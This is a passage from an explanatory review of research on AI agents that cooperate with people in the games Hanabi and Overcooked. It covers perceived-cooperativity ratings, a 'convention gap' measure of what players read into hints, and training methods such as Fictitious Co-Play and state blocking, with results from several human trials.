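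The researchers used the results to test two questionnaires, both answered on a scale from 1 (completely disagree) to 6 (completely agree). The Perceived Cooperativity Scale has 14 statements about how well a partner cooperated during one stretch of work. They are based on a theory of joint activity in which good partners make their intentions clear, behave dependably, respond to guidance and point out what matters most. The Teaming Perception Scale has nine statements, three each on the team as a whole, the respondent's contribution and the partner's contribution. Both questionnaires have a version for human partners with nearly identical wording, so researchers can compare people with machines.

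The table gives average ratings from the Hanabi games.

| What participants rated | Person | Piers (rule-based) | Rainbow (learned) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived cooperativity, whole scale | 4.1 | 3.7 | 2.4 |
| Partner made clear what it wanted to achieve | 3.8 | 3.7 | 2.3 |
| Partner's reactions were predictable | 3.7 | 3.7 | 2.3 |
| Partner was dependable | 4.4 | 4.0 | 2.1 |
| Partner could use information I shared | 4.6 | 4.3 | 2.6 |
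| Sense of being a team | 4.7 | 4.4 | 2.8 |
| Partner's contribution | 4.4 | 3.9 | 2.4 |
| My own contribution | 4.5 | 4.7 | 4.6 |

People rated Piers slightly lower than the human partners on cooperativity, but its overall teaming score was not significantly different from theirs. Participants learned whether each partner had been a person or a machine after the games but before giving their ratings, so the small difference may partly reflect their attitudes to machines. Knowing that a partner was a machine can't explain the much larger gap between Piers and Rainbow, since participants knew that both were.

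Rainbow's low ratings don't show that people dislike learned agents in general. In *Behavioral Evaluation of Hanabi Rainbow DQN Agents and Rule-Based Agents*, Canaan, Gao and colleagues (2020) trained Rainbow agents with various rule-based partners and found that most learned to play well only with partners they had met in training. Attig and colleagues therefore expected their version of Rainbow to be hard to understand, and they note that agents trained with a single partner tend to make more mistakes with other partners. Their article doesn't report game scores, so readers can't tell how much of the gap in ratings reflects worse play.

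### Does disliked mean illegible?

Siu and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning needs to produce agents whose intentions people can understand and whose behaviour they can predict. The Other-Play agent may have fallen short on both counts. Participants said they understood SmartBot better, and three games would give a newcomer little chance to work out private signals, such as the fifth-card hint that some Other-Play agents use.

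But the complaint about wasted hints is that the agent fails to understand the person, as when someone hints at a card and the agent throws that card away. The person may still understand the agent's move, since an agent can be easy to read and ignore the conventions its partner is using. Siu and colleagues counted "The agent does not understand my intentions" as a question about legibility, which is how well the person understands the agent, but the question is about how well the agent understands the person.

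Ratings of legibility also depend on what people think of the agent's ability. In the study by Attig and colleagues, perceived cooperativity correlated with perceived competence at between 0.67 and 0.84, depending on the partner. Answers to the separate statements tended to rise and fall together, as they would if people were largely reporting one general impression. Ratings for clear aims and predictable reactions were each 1.4 points lower for Rainbow than for Piers. Dependability was 1.9 points lower, and ratings of whether the partner could use shared information, point out what was most important and try to solve problems were each 1.7 points lower. You might expect clear aims and predictable reactions to show the largest drops if illegibility were the main problem with Rainbow.

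Surprising moves are similarly hard to interpret, because they might be clever moves that people can't follow or they might be mistakes. According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory, strange or seemingly illogical moves did the most damage to players' trust in the 2021 study. The 2025 finding about dominated moves suggests that mistakes are a substantial part of the explanation, because throwing away a playable card is often a bad move that the partner can easily recognise, and making the agent's reasons clearer would not make it a good one.

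People may also blame the agent for failures that both partners caused. Participants in Attig and colleagues' study rated their own contribution about equally highly with all three partners. With Rainbow, those who rated their contribution higher tended to rate the agent as less competent (a correlation of −0.36). This could be blame, or an accurate judgement by people doing their best with a poor partner. Hanabi gives players little choice about whether to cooperate, and participants' answers to the three statements about their own contribution were not very consistent with each other.

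A direct test of legibility would ask players what a hint meant or what the agent would do next, then check whether they were right. Neither Siu and colleagues nor Attig and colleagues did this. Researchers can also look at how people play instead of asking their opinion, as *The Convention Gap* (2026) does to study reliance on conventions.

The later studies settle some of the doubts about the 2021 result. The 2025 experiment confirmed, with many more participants, that score is a poor guide to which partner people prefer. The 2026 study tested a different pair of agents and again found that people preferred the rule-based agent to the learned one. It also showed that people can rate an artificial partner almost as highly as a human one. However, neither comparison of a rule-based agent with a learned one separates the effect of the training method from the effect of how well the agent suits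 human partners.

The division between learned and rule-based agents has never been strict. *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (Kantack, 2021) describes an agent, Cyclone, that combines the two. It weighs twelve features of the game, such as the chance that a card is playable and whether a hint singles out one card. Kantack first set the weights to imitate 376 of his own decisions, then adjusted a second version to score as highly as possible when partnered with the first. In a contest at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, 21 people played two games with each of seven agents. Cyclone won with an average of 16.5 points, about 4 more than an agent trained with Off-Belief Learning.

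The contest ranked agents by score, so Cyclone's win does not show that people liked it best. Some of its habits might well have annoyed them. People usually try to keep 5s, but once the deck is down to 29 cards, Cyclone freely discards the 5 of any colour that has not been started. Kantack found that giving up on cards that are unlikely to be played could raise the average score, even though it rules out a perfect 25. A partner hoping for 25 could easily mistake such a discard for a blunder.

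Allen proposed an experiment to help determine whether people rated the agent poorly because they couldn't understand its moves or because it played badly. Participants would repeat the 2021 games with the same agent, but could ask it afterwards why it had made a particular move. He predicted that a good explanation would make people trust the agent more even though it played no differently. If their ratings stayed low after they understood its reasons, the problem would more likely be the moves themselves.

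## What Hanabi players read into a hint

Players' moves can show what they take a partner's hints to mean, which their ratings don't. If a player often plays cards that look risky given the known facts, and those cards rarely fail, the player has probably inferred more from their partner's choice of hints than the hints' literal content. *The Convention Gap*, which Makoto Fukushima and two colleagues published in September 2026, measures this difference for people and for artificial agents.

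### Predicted and actual failures

For each card that someone plays, the researchers work out the chance that it won't fit on its pile, using only the hints given so far and the cards the player can see. Call this chance *p*, and let *y* be 1 if the card fails and 0 if it fits. Over *N* plays,

convention gap = (p₁ + … + p_N)/N − (y₁ + … + y_N)/N.

The first term is the predicted failure rate and the second is the actual rate, so a positive gap means that cards failed less often than predicted from the literal content of the hints.

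In the paper's worked example, you know from hints that a card is red or blue and that its rank is between 2 and 5. The red pile has reached 1 and the blue pile has reached 3, so the card fits only if it is a red 2 or a blue 4. You can see one red 2, one red 3, one red 4 and one blue 3 in your partner's hand and the discard pile. That leaves eight unseen cards that match the hints: two blue 4s and one each of the red 2, red 3, red 4, red 5, blue 2 and blue 5. Three of the eight would fit, so the chance of failure is 5/8. If cards in this position actually failed one time in eight, the gap between the calculated and actual failure rates would be 50 percentage points. The full calculation also accounts for hints about the rest of your hand.

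The researchers prove that the gap approaches zero over many games if three conditions hold:

1. The shuffle is fair.
2. The partner's choices depend on the hidden cards only through what those choices openly reveal. For example, the partner might pick one of your cards at random and name its colour or rank.
3. The player goes only by the record of the game, without outside cues such as chat or a telling pause.

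Under these conditions, every deck order that fits the record is equally likely, so counting the unseen cards gives the right odds. In about two million simulated plays that met all three conditions, the gap was −0.01 percentage points.

If the shuffle is fair and the player has no outside cues, a nonzero gap means that the partner's choices carried extra information. The two players need not share an arbitrary convention, because a partner who simply points out playable cards also breaks the second condition. In one simulation with such a partner, a player who always played the card just hinted had a gap of 15.5 points.

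A gap of zero is also hard to interpret, because someone who plays only cards that are certain to fit will always have one, however much their partner's hints imply.

### People playing with people and with agents

The researchers compared three sets of two-player games: 425 that people played with each other on the website hanab.live, logged games from a 2017 experiment in which people played with AI partners, and 4,900 simulated games among seven rule-based agents.

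| Who played the cards | Predicted failures | Actual failures | Convention gap (percentage points) | Plays that were certain to succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with human partners | 31.4% | 5.3% | +26.2 | 42% |
| People with AI partners | 39.1% | 22.7% | +16.4 | 35% |
| Rule-based agents with each other | 8.0% | 8.6% | −0.6 | 82% |

The figure for rule-based agents is close to zero mainly because they took so few risks. Four of the seven never played a card that could fail. On plays that could fail, the gap was +45.2 points for people with human partners, +25.2 for people with AI partners and −3.5 for the rule-based agents. These comparisons are observational. The three sets of games come from different platforms and different groups of players, so the type of partner may not explain the whole difference between the two human rows.

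People in human pairs often chose better than they would have by always playing the card with the lowest predicted risk. The cards they played looked slightly riskier but failed only 5.3 per cent of the time, while the lowest-risk cards on the same turns would have failed 15.6 per cent of the time. The timing of hints also helped to predict which card someone would play. These results would fit with players drawing on conventions, though we can't rule out outside cues from the logs.

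Sidji, Smith and Rogerson (2023) catalogued Hanabi players' conventions in *The Hidden Rules of Hanabi*. *The Convention Gap* identifies three possible explanations for the gap that overlap with their list. Players may favour their newest card, give hints only about cards that will eventually be played, and read meaning into the timing of a hint.

Because the hanab.live community teaches its conventions, two of its players can share a system before they first meet. Fukushima and Puphal looked for signs of this in the same games in a follow-up paper from October 2026. The gap was 26.6 points for pairs with five or more games together, and still 22.1 for pairs with one game together in which neither player appeared in more than two games. This fits with players arriving with a shared system, but the games cover only nine days in February 2026, so some of these apparent strangers may have played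 together before.

### Agents that choose hints for a purpose

The games with AI partners come from Eger, Martens and Alfaro Córdoba (2017), in *An Intentional AI for Hanabi*. They wanted an agent that would play well with people, and started from the idea that people expect a partner's actions to have a purpose. The logs cover three agents, which work as follows in the released code:

- **Outer**, based on an earlier agent by Hirotaka Osawa, looks for a playable card in the person's hand and names its colour or rank, choosing at random between whichever of the two it has not yet named.
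- **Intentional** first decides what it wants the person to do with each card: play it, discard it or keep it. It then predicts how the person would respond to each possible hint and gives the one that best serves those aims. It rejects hints that it expects to cause an unwanted play or discard.
- **Full** chooses hints in the same way, but also assumes that the person's hints have a purpose. After receiving a hint, it plays one of the cards the hint pointed out if that card might fit. Otherwise, it discards one that might be useless.

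According to Eger's summary of the project, *Intentional AI for Hanabi*, the predictions take account of the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims. These describe how cooperative speakers choose their words, for instance by staying relevant and giving as much information as the listener needs. The new agent did better than Osawa's when playing with people, but about the same when playing with another AI agent. The original experiment had 224 participants and 1,211 games. The logs used in 2026 include later games, which bring the total to 228 participants and 2,040 games.

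| AI partner | Predicted failures of people's plays | Actual failures of people's plays | Convention gap (percentage points) | Failures of the agent's own plays | Average team score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 38.5% | 14.4% | +24.1 | 15.4% | 7.2 |
| Intentional | 37.9% | 17.6% | +20.2 | under 0.1% | 12.1 |
| Outer | 40.6% | 34.4% | +6.2 | under 0.1% | 2.9 |

People took about the same literal risk with all three agents, but their cards failed about twice as often with Outer. One reason is that Outer ignores what the person might do with any other cards its hint points out. Only 44 per cent of the cards its hints pointed out were playable, compared with 57 per cent for Full and 59 per cent for Intentional. When people played a card straight after a hint, it failed 31 per cent of the time with Outer and about 8 per cent with each of the others.

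Taken literally, Outer's hints ruled out an average of 39 per cent of the remaining possibilities across the person's hand, slightly more than the other agents' hints did. But the cards they pointed out were not a good match for the cards the person should play. People seem to have treated hints as invitations to play the cards indicated, which was safer with hints from the two agents that predicted people's responses.

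The difference also appeared when the same people played with different agents. The server picked an agent at random for each game, and 69 people played with both Full and Outer. Their gap averaged 16.0 points higher with Full, and it was higher for 57 of them. For the 64 people who played with both Intentional and Outer, the gap averaged 18.8 points higher with Intentional and was higher for 58 of them. Among people who played at least three games with each agent, the gap was higher with Full than with Outer for all 22, and higher with Intentional than with Outer for 20 of 21. Full and Intentional did not differ reliably.

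These comparisons rule out the possibility that Outer happened to get worse players, but they don't rule out learning, because people chose how many games to play and met the agents in different orders. Two people supplied 53 per cent of all the human plays, and half of the participants played no more than two games. Leaving those two people out hardly changes the result. The overall gap is still 17.6 points higher with Full than with Outer, and 14.9 points higher with Intentional than with Outer.

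### When the extra meaning is missing

Players sometimes play a card that no hint has pointed out. If these cards were random draws from the possibilities, 68.5 per cent would be expected to fail in human pairs, but only 22.3 per cent did. With AI partners, the expected failure rate was 72.2 per cent and the actual rate was 84.3 per cent, so people did worse than chance.

A likely explanation is that the agents tend to point out playable cards, which makes the cards they don't point out less likely to be playable than a simple count suggests. The logs don't show why people played these cards anyway. Some may have seen a signal in the agent's behaviour that wasn't there, and others may have been guessing. These plays made up 5 per cent of the total, and with Full the excess of failures was small enough to be due to chance.

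Full shows the risk of reading meaning into someone else's hints. The cards it played failed 16.9 percentage points less often than predicted, which suggests that people's hints carried extra information, but it lost many lives by acting on them. Teams with Full lost all their lives in 61 per cent of games, compared with 26 per cent for teams with Intentional, which almost never played a card unless it was certain to fit. In the games they survived, teams averaged 18.5 points with Full and 16.4 with Intentional. This comparison favours Full because it leaves out more of Full's failed games, but it suggests that guessing at a partner's meaning can raise the score when the guesses are right.

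In *Implicit Communication of Actionable Information in Human-AI Teams*, Liang, Proft and colleagues (2019) also tested an agent that chose hints by what they would imply. They compared it with an agent that chose hints using entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and collected 246 completed survey responses. *The Convention Gap* reports that 41 per cent of people who played with the first agent judged their teammate to be human, compared with 24 per cent for the second. Like the 2017 experiment, this result suggests that people notice how a partner chooses its hints, though judging a partner to be human doesn't show that they understood it.

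The 2026 researchers also paired a new version of Full with language models from OpenAI and Alibaba's Qwen family. Full's cards failed 12 to 38 percentage points less often than predicted, so the models' hints carried extra information too. The models were mostly cautious players. Of the cards GPT-5.4 played, 96 per cent were certain to fit, and in 50 games it played 158 cards while Full played 391. The experiment used one kind of prompt and stopped games after 30 rounds, so it is weak evidence of how well language models in general can interpret a partner's hints.

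### From literal play to conventions

Off-Belief Learning is a useful comparison because its level 1 agents learn to take past actions literally, and each later level learns to read more into them. The researchers measured the gap for five levels, including a level 5 agent that Hu and colleagues released but did not report on in their paper. Each agent played with copies of itself.

| Players | Predicted failures | Actual failures | Convention gap (percentage points) | Average score |
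|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 7.8% | 6.3% | +1.6 | 21.1 |
| Level 2 | 15.4% | 3.0% | +12.4 | 23.5 |
| Level 3 | 19.1% | 2.2% | +16.9 | 24.0 |
| Level 4 | 22.3% | 2.5% | +19.9 | 24.1 |
| Level 5 | 24.1% | 2.4% | +21.7 | 24.2 |
| People on hanab.live | 31.4% | 5.3% | +26.2 | 18.5 |

The higher levels play cards that look riskier judged on the facts, but those cards fail less often than the ones level 1 plays. The last row shows that the gap does not measure skill.

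Fukushima and Puphal broke these totals down by situation to find out where the extra meaning came from. At level 5, about three-quarters of the gap comes from the habit of playing a card immediately after a colour hint points it out. A colour hint reveals nothing about rank, and on the facts alone these cards would fail 41 per cent of the time. They fail 0.8 per cent of the time because the agents have come to use a colour hint to mean that the card is playable. People do nearly the same, with a gap of 41 points in this situation compared with 40 for level 5.

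People's largest lead is in hints that refer to a card other than the one pointed out. The hanab.live community teaches one version, the finesse. For example, two players might agree that a hint about a card that can't be played yet sometimes means "you hold the missing card, and it is your newest one". When people played a card right after a colour hint to a different card, their gap was 61 points, compared with 14 for level 5. In the clearest cases, 193 plays of a card that no hint had ever pointed out, the predicted failure rate was 69.6 per cent and the actual rate was 5.7 per cent.

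Such plays after a colour hint to another card make up 0.3 per cent of level 5's plays, compared with 2.6 per cent of people's. Fukushima and Puphal suggest that the training method may be the obstacle, because levels built up from literal play may never arrive at a meaning that players have agreed on outright. Outside the situations where people's gap exceeded every agent's, the human pattern was about as close to level 2 as to level 5. Adding more levels therefore seems unlikely to produce the missing conventions.

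The same pattern appeared in the 1,858 human games released for the Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge. None of those games were in the first set, but they came from the same website, so they don't show whether other communities play this way.

Human proxies can easily lose rare conventions when they learn by imitation. Fukushima and Puphal trained a model on 1,700 of the released games. It learned to play a card after a colour hint, but its gap for plays after a colour hint to another card was −6 points, compared with people's +61. The model was so weak that it lost all its lives when paired with a copy of itself, so the researchers measured its play alongside a level 5 agent, which doesn't use such hints as people do. The challenge's own proxies learned from many times more games and may have kept these conventions, but the researchers did not test them.

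### Mismatched partners and blocked conventions

Players make mistakes when they read too much into a hint that their partner means literally. When Fukushima and Puphal paired a level 5 agent with a level 1 agent, the level 5 agent failed on 13.3 per cent of the cards it played right after a colour hint, compared with about 1 per cent when it played with a copy of itself. The mixed team averaged 19.3 points, less than the 21.1 that two level 1 agents score together. Levels 2 to 5 worked well with one another, probably because each level mostly keeps the conventions of the level below and adds to them.

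The researchers then measured how level 5 agents scored without particular conventions. Whenever an agent was about to make a forbidden play, it had to take its next-best action instead. When agents could not play a card immediately after a colour hint, their average score fell from 24.1 to 22.1, but they often played the card on a later turn, still treating it as playable. When they could not play any card about which they had received only colour hints, the score fell by 5.8 points and the gap shrank to 3.5 percentage points.

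A second experiment divided the agents' plays into narrower situations and blocked the eight that contributed most to the gap. Blocking any frequent play disrupts a game, so the researchers also blocked plays at random equally often. Blocking the most important situation lowered the score by 0.39 points, compared with 0.27 for random blocking. None of the eight clearly lowered the score more than random blocking did. The eight separate losses added up to 0.77 points, but blocking all eight situations at once lowered the score by 1.84. When only one situation was blocked, the agents could use other plays to act on much the same information.

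A convention's share of the gap is therefore a poor guide to how much the team depends on it. The agents did not retrain after the blocking, and retraining would probably have reduced the losses. The researchers could not measure the value of the finesse this way because no level uses it often enough.

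## Overcooked agents trained for partners they have not met

Carroll and colleagues built the research version of Overcooked in 2019 as a simplified copy of the commercial video game. Two cooks move at the same time around a small kitchen laid out as a grid. Both can see the whole kitchen, but they cannot talk. At each time step, a cook can move one square, wait, or interact with whatever is in front of them, for example to pick up an onion. To make a soup, the cooks put three onions in a pot, let them cook for 20 time steps, put the soup in a dish and carry it to the serving counter. Each delivery earns a shared reward of 20 points.

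Most studies use the same five kitchens:

- Cramped Room is a small space where the cooks easily bump into each other.
- Asymmetric Advantages puts each cook closer to a different part of the job, such as filling pots or delivering soup.
- Coordination Ring is a narrow loop, where cooks who go round in opposite directions block each other.
- Forced Coordination separates the cooks so that neither can make and serve a soup alone.
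- Counter Circuit has a long counter in the middle. Passing onions across it saves carrying them round, but this isn't obvious to new players.

The ring poses the same problem as the corridor, with clockwise and anticlockwise in place of left and right.

### Practising with an imitation of a person

Carroll and colleagues compared agents trained only with other agents to agents trained with a model of a person. The first group included self-play agents and agents trained in a population of three. The second group trained with a model that imitated human players and stayed fixed during training. In most kitchens, these agents began with self-play and moved gradually to the human model, because otherwise they tended to let the model do the cooking and never learned to play well themselves.

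The researchers then tested every agent with a human proxy built from separate recordings. Self-play agents scored far lower with the proxy than with their own copies, and often did no better than a model that only imitated people. Some of this drop was unavoidable because the proxy was a weaker player, so the researchers also trained a reference agent with the test proxy itself. The self-play agents scored well below this reference agent, while the agent trained with the human model came closer to it.

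In the trial with people, 60 participants each played all five kitchens with one type of agent. In three kitchens, people scored higher with the agent trained on the human model than with either of the other agents. In the other two, they did about as well with it as with the better of the others. Its overall lead over both was statistically significant. In some kitchens, people scored higher with it than human pairs had.

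The evidence for a lead over self-play, however, depended on which games were counted. The researchers had excluded 41 games that were incomplete or in which people mostly watched the agent or got in its way, perhaps to see how it would react. When the uncooperative games were included, the difference from self-play narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06), but the difference from the population-trained agents remained significant.

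Carroll and colleagues also observed that self-play agents in Coordination Ring usually acted as if everyone would go the same way round for a given part of the job, and kept colliding with people until the people gave way. The agent trained with the human model tended to follow the person's choice of route when carrying onions, but took the shorter path when fetching soup, whichever way the person went. In Asymmetric Advantages, self-play agents used only one of the two pots and waited beside it while the person filled the other.

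### Creating varied partners without human data

Recording people is slow and expensive, so researchers looked for ways to generate practice partners by computer. Several methods first build a population of partners, then stop training the partners and train a new agent to score as highly as possible on average with partners drawn from that population. The new agent is the one that will play with people. A policy that does as well as possible with a given set of partners is called a best response to them.

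Fictitious Co-Play, which DJ Strouse and colleagues introduced in 2021, builds the population from ordinary self-play:

1. Run self-play several times from different random seeds.
2. Save a copy of each agent early in training, midway and at the end.
3. Train the new agent as a best response to all the saved copies.

Training runs with different random seeds produce partners with different habits, and half-trained copies stand in for slow or clumsy partners. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) took three copies from each of ten runs, for a total of 30 partners.

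These partners all learned from the game's reward, whatever their skill, but a person may want something else. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a person who dislikes onions and is cooking in a kitchen that has both onions and tomatoes. The person starts a tomato soup, but the Fictitious Co-Play agent adds onions anyway, and the mixed soup is worth nothing.

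Hidden-utility self-play deals with this by giving practice partners private preferences. The designer lists events that can happen in the kitchen and gives each partner a reward based on its own weighting of those events. *CooT* (Wang, Chuang and colleagues, 2026) describes one partner that loses points for picking up dishes and another that gains points for standing still. Each partner trains alongside a teammate that pursues the ordinary score and can't see the private reward. The designer then keeps a varied selection of these partners and trains the final agent with them. The range of preferences still depends on which events the designer listed.

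Generative models can create new training partners, so an agent is not limited to a fixed set. GAMMA, which Yancheng Liang and colleagues published in 2024, uses a variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks trained on recorded games. One network compresses a partner's play into a short list of numbers, and the other turns those numbers back into a way of playing. Choosing new numbers at random produces a new partner, which may play unlike any in the recordings.

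Another option is to train an agent with partners whose conventions differ as much as possible. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) tested such an agent, called CoMeDi, with 25 people in Coordination Ring. People scored higher on average with CoMeDi than with an expert human partner, with whom they averaged 3.25, though the evidence for the difference was modest (p = 0.045). Their average with each of the other three agents in the trial was no higher than 3.25.

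### Unfamiliar situations or clashing conventions?

An agent may score poorly with a new partner because their conventions clash, or because the partner leads it into a situation that never came up in training. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) separate these explanations with a variant of the cat-and-dog guessing game. Alice sees the pet and presses one of several buttons, each of which lights one of two bulbs. Whichever button she presses, an odd-numbered bulb means one animal and an even-numbered bulb means the other, so Bob can always work out the answer without a convention. Self-play agents still failed with new partners, because each Bob had learned only about the buttons that its own Alice pressed. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random succeeded with everyone.

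The researchers then looked for the same weakness in Overcooked. They trained ten agents by ordinary self-play and ten more that practised from a wider range of situations. For the second group, they had every pair of agents play together, saved every tenth situation, and started later practice games from saved situations chosen at random. They repeated this ten times during training. Each agent still learned only from games with copies of itself, so two different agents could not develop a shared convention. The table gives average scores.

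| Kitchen | Ordinary self-play: with own copies | Ordinary self-play: with other runs | Varied starts: with own copies | Varied starts: with other runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

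Gessler and colleagues conclude that most of the failures came from unfamiliar situations, and that Overcooked is therefore not a suitable test of zero-shot coordination. Their results support this most clearly in Forced Coordination, where the gap between agents' scores with their own copies and with agents from other training runs fell from 61 points to about 8. In Coordination Ring, the gap fell only from 118 points to 71, so clashing conventions may still explain much of it. The saved situations also came from games between the same agents that later met in the test, which gave those agents an advantage they wouldn't have with a person.

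The earlier scores may therefore be weaker evidence that agents learned their partners' conventions. Half-trained partners leave dishes in odd places and get in the way, so an agent that practises with them sees more of the kitchen's possible situations. It may then do better with people without having learned anything about their conventions. The same could be true of an agent trained with a human model, which behaves more randomly than a self-play agent. In Cramped Room and Asymmetric Advantages, where self-play agents in this experiment had almost no trouble playing with agents from other training runs, a good cross-play score is even weaker evidence about conventions.

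Carroll and colleagues had considered this explanation in 2019 and thought it unlikely, partly because a planning program, which works out a nearly optimal plan from any situation, also did badly with the human proxy. The main problem seemed to be that it planned as if its partner would move as efficiently as possible. An agent can therefore fail because its plans require a more efficient partner than it has, even when the situation is familiar and there is no clash of conventions.

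Of 5,000 situations that the CoMeDi agent met in its trial with people, 2,349 matched one of its training conventions with a probability above one half. The rest did not clearly match any single convention, so an agent trained only for a few fixed styles of play would probably have been poorly prepared for much of what people did.

Comparing scores between papers is also risky. In Forced Coordination, self-play agents averaged about 200 with their own copies in experiments by both Gessler and colleagues and Kang and colleagues. With agents from other runs, they averaged 138 in Gessler and colleagues' experiment and 10 in Kang and colleagues'. A new method could look like a huge or small improvement depending on which baseline a reader used.

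Gessler and colleagues designed OvercookedV2 so that practice in varied situations would not be enough to prepare agents for new partners. Cooks can see only nearby squares, recipes change, and only one cook can see which recipe to make. In some layouts, that cook can give up points to press a button that shows the recipe to both. In others, the cooks have to settle on a signal during the game, using feedback about which deliveries were correct, or work out the recipe from the ingredients their partner puts in the pot. Across the six layouts, agents trained from varied situations averaged 137 to 192 points with copies of themselves, but only −55 to 112 with agents from other training runs. Other-Play and Fictitious Co-Play didn't solve the layouts either.

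In Chirra and colleagues' 2026 tests, programs written by language models largely closed this gap. The best model's programs for each layout averaged between 137 and 218 when paired with programs from separate runs. Some of them signal a convention, detect when the partner doesn't follow it, and switch to another. GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the six layouts when asked, so its programs probably didn't succeed by reproducing known solutions. Chirra and colleagues did not test any of these programs with people.

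### Changing the situation as well as the partner

If unfamiliar situations cause many of the failures, an agent could prepare by practising in many kitchens. Carroll and colleagues suggested this, and Kunal Jha and colleagues tried it in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025). Their agent plays only with copies of itself, but the positions of the onions, pots and serving counters change from game to game. Training raises the average over all the kitchens of *S*(π, π; *m*), the score of two copies of policy π in kitchen *m*. A habit such as always using the top pot then helps little, because the next kitchen may not have a pot there.

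Jha and colleagues found that the agent cooperated well with people and with agents trained by other methods, including in kitchens it had not seen. They concluded that self-play can prepare an agent for new partners if the surroundings vary enough.

But some choices remain arbitrary in every setting. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) used a simple game in which two agents must stand on the same one of two goals to score. Moving the goals doesn't settle which one to choose. Agents trained across many goal positions coped with new positions when paired with familiar partners. When the partners were also new, they scored only about half as much as agents that had also trained with varied partners.

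Zhang and colleagues therefore combined the two kinds of variety. They trained six partners by self-play in many kitchens and saved early, middle and late copies of each, as in Fictitious Co-Play. The final agent then practised with these partners in many kitchens. Jha and colleagues had tried a similar combination without much success, so the new agent also had to predict what the kitchen would look like at the next time step, which it could do well only by anticipating its partner's move. Cross-play scores were clearly lower without the prediction task.

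The agent learned to adjust to its partner's skill. In one Coordination Ring situation, the upper pot needs one more onion and the nearer pot needs two. With a well-trained partner, the agent tends to use the nearer pot, apparently because it can rely on its partner to add the last onion. With a less-trained partner, it is more likely to walk to the upper pot and get at least one soup started.

Kang and colleagues' method, state blocking, creates variety without redesigning the kitchen. It penalises practice partners for getting close to a chosen situation, so that they have to find another way to do the job. For a single blocked situation, the partner's reward at each step is

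ordinary reward − α/(*d* + ε),

where *d* is the distance between the current situation and the blocked one, α sets the strength of the penalty, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. Training alternates between two tasks:

1. Choose one or more situations from past games to block, and train a pair of partners that know which ones they are.
2. Train the final agent on the ordinary reward, pairing it half the time with a copy of itself and half the time with one of these partners. The final agent is not told what its partner is avoiding.

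Blocking something essential, such as picking up a plate, would produce useless partners, so the method estimates how much each block lowers the expected score and chooses the most damaging blocks less often as training goes on. In Counter Circuit, the resulting agents scored an average of 168 with agents from other training runs, compared with 38 for agents trained without the blocked partners.

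### Two trials with people in 2026

Kang and colleagues had 40 people each play 35 games of 60 seconds, one with each of seven types of agent in each of the five kitchens. Participants did not know which agent they were playing with, and the researchers varied the order. Four of the comparison agents were trained with plain self-play, Fictitious Co-Play, GAMMA and cross-environment training. The other two were trained with MEP, which rewards a population for making varied choices, and E3T, which uses a copy of the agent that sometimes acts at random as the practice partner.

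State blocking had the highest average score in every kitchen. Across the five kitchens, it averaged 2.9 deliveries per game, about 12 per cent more than E3T, which averaged 2.6 and was the next best of the agents for which the researchers reported this count. Fictitious Co-Play and GAMMA each averaged 1.4, and self-play averaged 1.2.

Games with the state-blocking agent also had the fewest collisions per delivery, where a collision is a move that the other player blocks. But dividing by deliveries favours a productive agent, which can bump into people just as often and still get a lower figure. To measure fluency, participants rated the statement "The AI partner and I coordinated well as a team" from 1 to 7 after each game, and the state-blocking agent again scored highest. It did not pass items more often than the others (1.4 times per game, compared with 1.5 for Fictitious Co-Play), so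 the delivery count alone doesn't show how much of the work was joint.

The comparison only partly tested cross-environment training. Kang and colleagues based that training on just the five standard kitchens, although the method's advantage is supposed to come from seeing a great many. They also tuned state blocking's settings for each kitchen.

Zhang and colleagues recruited 73 people and assigned each to either Counter Circuit or Coordination Ring. Everyone played one game of 200 time steps with each of six agents, in random order. The six were the new agent, Fictitious Co-Play, MEP, CoMeDi, cross-environment training and PACE, which tries to identify what kind of partner it has. After each game, participants answered seven questions on a scale from 1 to 5, including whether the agent adapted to them, got in their way or was frustrating.

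The agent trained with both kinds of variety scored significantly higher than all five others. People also said it adapted to them more, got in their way less and was less frustrating. It had never seen either kitchen before the test, whereas four of the other agents had trained in the kitchen where they were tested.

More variety among the practice partners doesn't seem to be enough to explain the result. The researchers measured how much the partners in each population differed in their choices in the five standard kitchens. The winning agent's partners scored 0.30, about the same as the 0.31 for Fictitious Co-Play and well below the 0.43 for CoMeDi.

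Each trial had a clear winner, but neither trial tested the other's winner, so we don't know which of the two is the better partner. State blocking was tested in more kitchens, but its agents had trained in all of them. The combined method is the better supported choice for a kitchen the agent has not seen.

### How well simulated partners predict results with people

In both of these trials, as in 2019, the agent that did best with human proxies also did best with people. But Carroll and colleagues found that the winner's lead was smaller with people than with the proxy. They suggested that people learn to work around an inflexible agent during a game, for example by staying out of its usual path, and that this helps self-play agents most. Their proxy couldn't learn during a game, so testing with it made self-play agents look worse than they were with people.

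The proxies were also trained on very little data. Zhang and colleagues built each test proxy from only three to five recorded games. Like Kang and colleagues, they used the human recordings from 2019, from which Carroll and colleagues had removed pairs who scored less than roughly what one person could manage alone. The proxies may therefore play better than many of the people an agent will meet. Proxies trained separately for the same kitchen are also based on much the same group of players.

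Cross-play, which uses no human data, was a much poorer predictor of how well agents played with people in Kang and colleagues' experiments. For each agent, the table compares its average score across the five kitchens when paired with agents from other runs of the same method to its deliveries in games with people.

| Training method | Average cross-play score | Deliveries per game with people |
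|---|---|---|
| State blocking | 279 | 2.9 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 224 | 1.4 |
| Self-play | 154 | 1.2 |
| GAMMA | 153 | 1.4 |
| E3T | 126 | 2.6 |
| MEP | 108 | 2.1 |

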